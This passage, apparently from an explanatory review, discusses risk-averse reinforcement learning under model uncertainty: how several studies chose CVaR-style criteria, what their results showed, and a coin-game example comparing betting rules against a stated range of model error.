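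The risk-averse policy lost about four times as much as the risk-neutral one in one test and nearly twice as much in the other. These results do not support the idea that aversion to model uncertainty improves performance in a real market. But they do not prove that the policy's caution was a mistake, because each test followed a single price path over about the same year, and caution, like insurance, looks wasteful in a year without a disaster. Testing its value would require many more periods, including some bad ones.

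### How the researchers chose the criterion

Risk shaping requires deriving the complete criterion in advance from a stated account of how wrong the model might be, and none of these researchers did that. Rajeswaran and colleagues did state in advance which physical properties were uncertain and by how much, but that account did not determine their choice to train on the worst tenth. Yoo and Woo had a rule for the size of the ambiguity set, but it was based on disagreement between networks trained on the same data, so it makes no allowance for an error that all the networks share.

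The other studies relied more directly on results. Rigter and colleagues tuned the risk level, and the settings of most competing methods, using performance in the real environment. Queeney and Benosman tried four sizes of alteration on two tasks and chose the one that best balanced safety and reward in the altered test settings. Larger alterations made the policies safer but reduced their rewards. Zeng and Dixit's robot made its choice after it reached the new terrain.

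Queeney and Benosman's comparison with training on several simulators gives some idea of how much a stated error model helps. When the designer knew which property would change and trained on the middle half of its test range, 76% of policies stayed within the safety limit, and the average reward was the highest of any method. The Wang transform, which did not use that knowledge, kept 80% of policies within the limit but earned a lower average reward. Queeney and Benosman did not test applying a risk measure across simulators that varied the relevant property.

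In the coin game, it is easy to start from a stated model error. Suppose the player's model gives a probability of heads of 0.6, but the player believes it could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. The player could win as little as 0.02 per round with the expected-value rule, and as little as 0.12 with the rule from CVaR at level 0.5. A player who bets on more heads only after 3 or fewer heads, and on fewer heads only after 8 or more, wins at least about 0.17 per round anywhere in that range.

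No CVaR level leads to this rule under the nominal model if the player judges each bet separately. Under that model, the bet after 4 heads loses 16.6% of the time and the bet after 8 loses 16.7%, so a CVaR player who refuses the first must also refuse the second. But if the probability of heads is really 0.4, the bet after 4 loses 63% of the time and the bet after 8 loses only 1%.
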